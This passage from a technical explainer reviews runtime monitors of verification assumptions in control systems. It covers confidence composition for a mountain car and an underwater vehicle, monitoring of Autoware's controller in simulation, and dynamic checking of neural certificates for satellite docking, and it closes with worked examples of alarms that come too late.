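A proof usually rests on several assumptions, and each may need its own monitor. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) use each monitor to estimate the probability that its assumption holds. They adjust these estimates to match recorded frequencies and combine them into one probability that the system will stay safe. The simplest way to combine the estimates is to multiply them.

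If two assumptions each hold with probability 0.9, multiplying gives a probability of 0.81 that both hold, which is correct if they fail independently. The true probability is 0.9 if the same fault always breaks both, and 0.8 if they never fail together.

The team tested this in simulation on two systems with neural network controllers. A mountain car had to reach the top of a hill within 110 steps, but the hill was sometimes steeper than the proof assumed. An underwater vehicle had to stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipeline, but one of its fins sometimes got stuck. One monitor checked whether the system's state (and, for the car, the sensor noise) was in the region where the proof had succeeded. The other checked whether recent measurements fitted the plant model.

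In the table, "ranking" is the chance that a monitor gives a higher score to a moment before a safe outcome than to one before a failure, so guessing would score 0.5. "Error" is the average gap between the stated probability and the actual frequency of safe outcomes.

| Monitor | Car, ranking | Car, error | Underwater vehicle, ranking | Underwater vehicle, error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified region | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.80 | 0.11 |
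| Plant model | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| Product of both | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.82 | 0.11 |

Multiplying the monitors' confidences helped considerably for the car but made little difference for the underwater vehicle. When Ruchkin and colleagues divided the confidence scale into ten ranges, the product overstated the probability of safety by about 18 percentage points in the worst range for both systems. Penalising overconfidence when adjusting the monitors corrected the overstatement for the underwater vehicle but not for the car.

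A broken assumption doesn't always lead to a failure. The car still succeeded in 18 per cent of cases where an assumption didn't hold, and the underwater vehicle in 6 per cent. Monitoring assumptions becomes less informative about safety as these rates rise.

### Monitoring real driving software

*Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) applies the ModelPlex approach to Autoware, an open-source driving system. Autoware's controller is too complex to verify directly, so Ishii uses a much simpler model of a vehicle steering towards a point on its planned route. Ishii proves that the modelled vehicle stays within a narrow band around its path and has the right speed whenever it reaches the target point. A script then checks recordings of Autoware against the constraints in the proof.

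The recordings came from 163 driving tasks on a map of Shinjuku in Tokyo, run in a simple simulator and in AWSIM, which has a physics engine. Ishii divided the recordings into approaches to individual target points, and the table gives the percentage with each result. "Missed" means the vehicle did not come within the stated tolerances of the target position and speed. The remaining 9 to 13 per cent of approaches did not meet the proof's starting conditions.

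| Simulator | Tolerances | No alarm, reached | Alarm, reached | Alarm, missed | No alarm, missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.2 m, 0.8 m/s | 83.9 | 1.1 | 5.7 | 0 |
| Simple | 0.05 m, 0.8 m/s | 63.9 | 6.6 | 20.1 | 0 |
| Simple | 0.2 m, 3.2 m/s | 84.6 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| AWSIM | 0.2 m, 0.8 m/s | 77.3 | 1.2 | 10.3 | 0 |
| AWSIM | 0.05 m, 0.8 m/s | 43.7 | 3.8 | 39.8 | 0 |
| AWSIM | 0.2 m, 3.2 m/s | 77.7 | 6.4 | 4.8 | 0 |

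The vehicle never missed a target without an alarm. Tightening the position tolerance to 5 centimetres caused many more alarms, including more on approaches that succeeded. Loosening the speed tolerance also led to more alarms on successful approaches, because more of the approaches that broke the model's constraints counted as successful.

The proof does not fully explain the zeros in the last column, because it shows that some sequence of commands takes the model to its target, not that Autoware will issue such a sequence. The script checks whether each measured state and command meets the model's constraints, but it never compares the vehicle's movement with the model's equations, so it is closer to a controller check than a plant check. The results are therefore good evidence that the constraints predict success in these simulators, but weaker evidence that the proof applies to a real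 car. The script ran after the drives, although Ishii considers it fast enough to run during them.

### Checking a certificate ahead of the plant

Verifying a large neural certificate over the whole state space can take too long. In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) instead use a monitor that verifies the certificate during operation. At each step, the monitor uses the plant model and the limits on commands to over-approximate the states the plant could soon reach, then verifies the certificate only in that region.

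Suppose measurements arrive every ε seconds and each check takes less than ε. If the monitor looks 2ε + h seconds ahead, a pass guarantees that the certificate's conditions hold along the plant's path for at least the next h seconds. The extra 2ε covers the time for the check and the wait for the next result.

In a simulated satellite docking task with six state variables, the monitor's checks took less than 16 milliseconds on average, while the controller acted every 100 milliseconds. The guarantee requires every check to finish in time, but the published times are averages. Full verification of one certificate had not finished after two hours. For another certificate, which was known to be faulty, the monitor gave a warning in 5 of 323 runs when it looked 4 seconds ahead and in 181 when it looked 20 seconds ahead. A warning means that the certificate fails somewhere the satellite might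 go, not that a collision is near.

This method relies on the plant model to look ahead, so it can detect a faulty certificate but not a wrong model. If the thrusters are stronger than the model assumes, the real satellite could leave the region that the monitor has checked.

### When an alarm is missing or too late

A monitor tests the model only in situations the plant has encountered. In calm air, the faulty vehicle with a = 1.2 never sets off the alarm, because the computed push is 0.2x, or at most 0.04 while the vehicle is within 0.2. It could drive for months in calm weather without an alarm, and its model would still be wrong when the wind picked up.

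A monitor can fail to detect a fault until the accident happens. A vehicle approaching the rut described earlier passes every check up to an offset of 0.1, and the next step can take it to 0.35, which is already outside its lane when the monitor detects the rut. Before any alarm, the vehicle's offset is at most 0.2, which leaves a margin of 0.1, so the alarm comes in time only if the first bad step exceeds the model's limit by no more than 0.1. Statistical alarms can take much longer. At ten steps per second, the 350-step delay in the robot example would last 35 seconds.

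Even an early alarm helps only if the plant can still be kept safe. In the steady wind, the faulty vehicle's offset is 0.17 when the alarm goes off at step 2. If its steering is strong enough, switching to u = −x reduces the offset to 0.134 at the next step and keeps the vehicle within the lane. But the original proof needed commands of only up to 0.1, so the vehicle's steering may be limited to that. In that case, full steering only cancels the wind, and the offset grows by a fifth at every step, to 0.204, 0.245, 0.294 and 0.353. The vehicle leaves the lane at step 6, four steps after the alarm.
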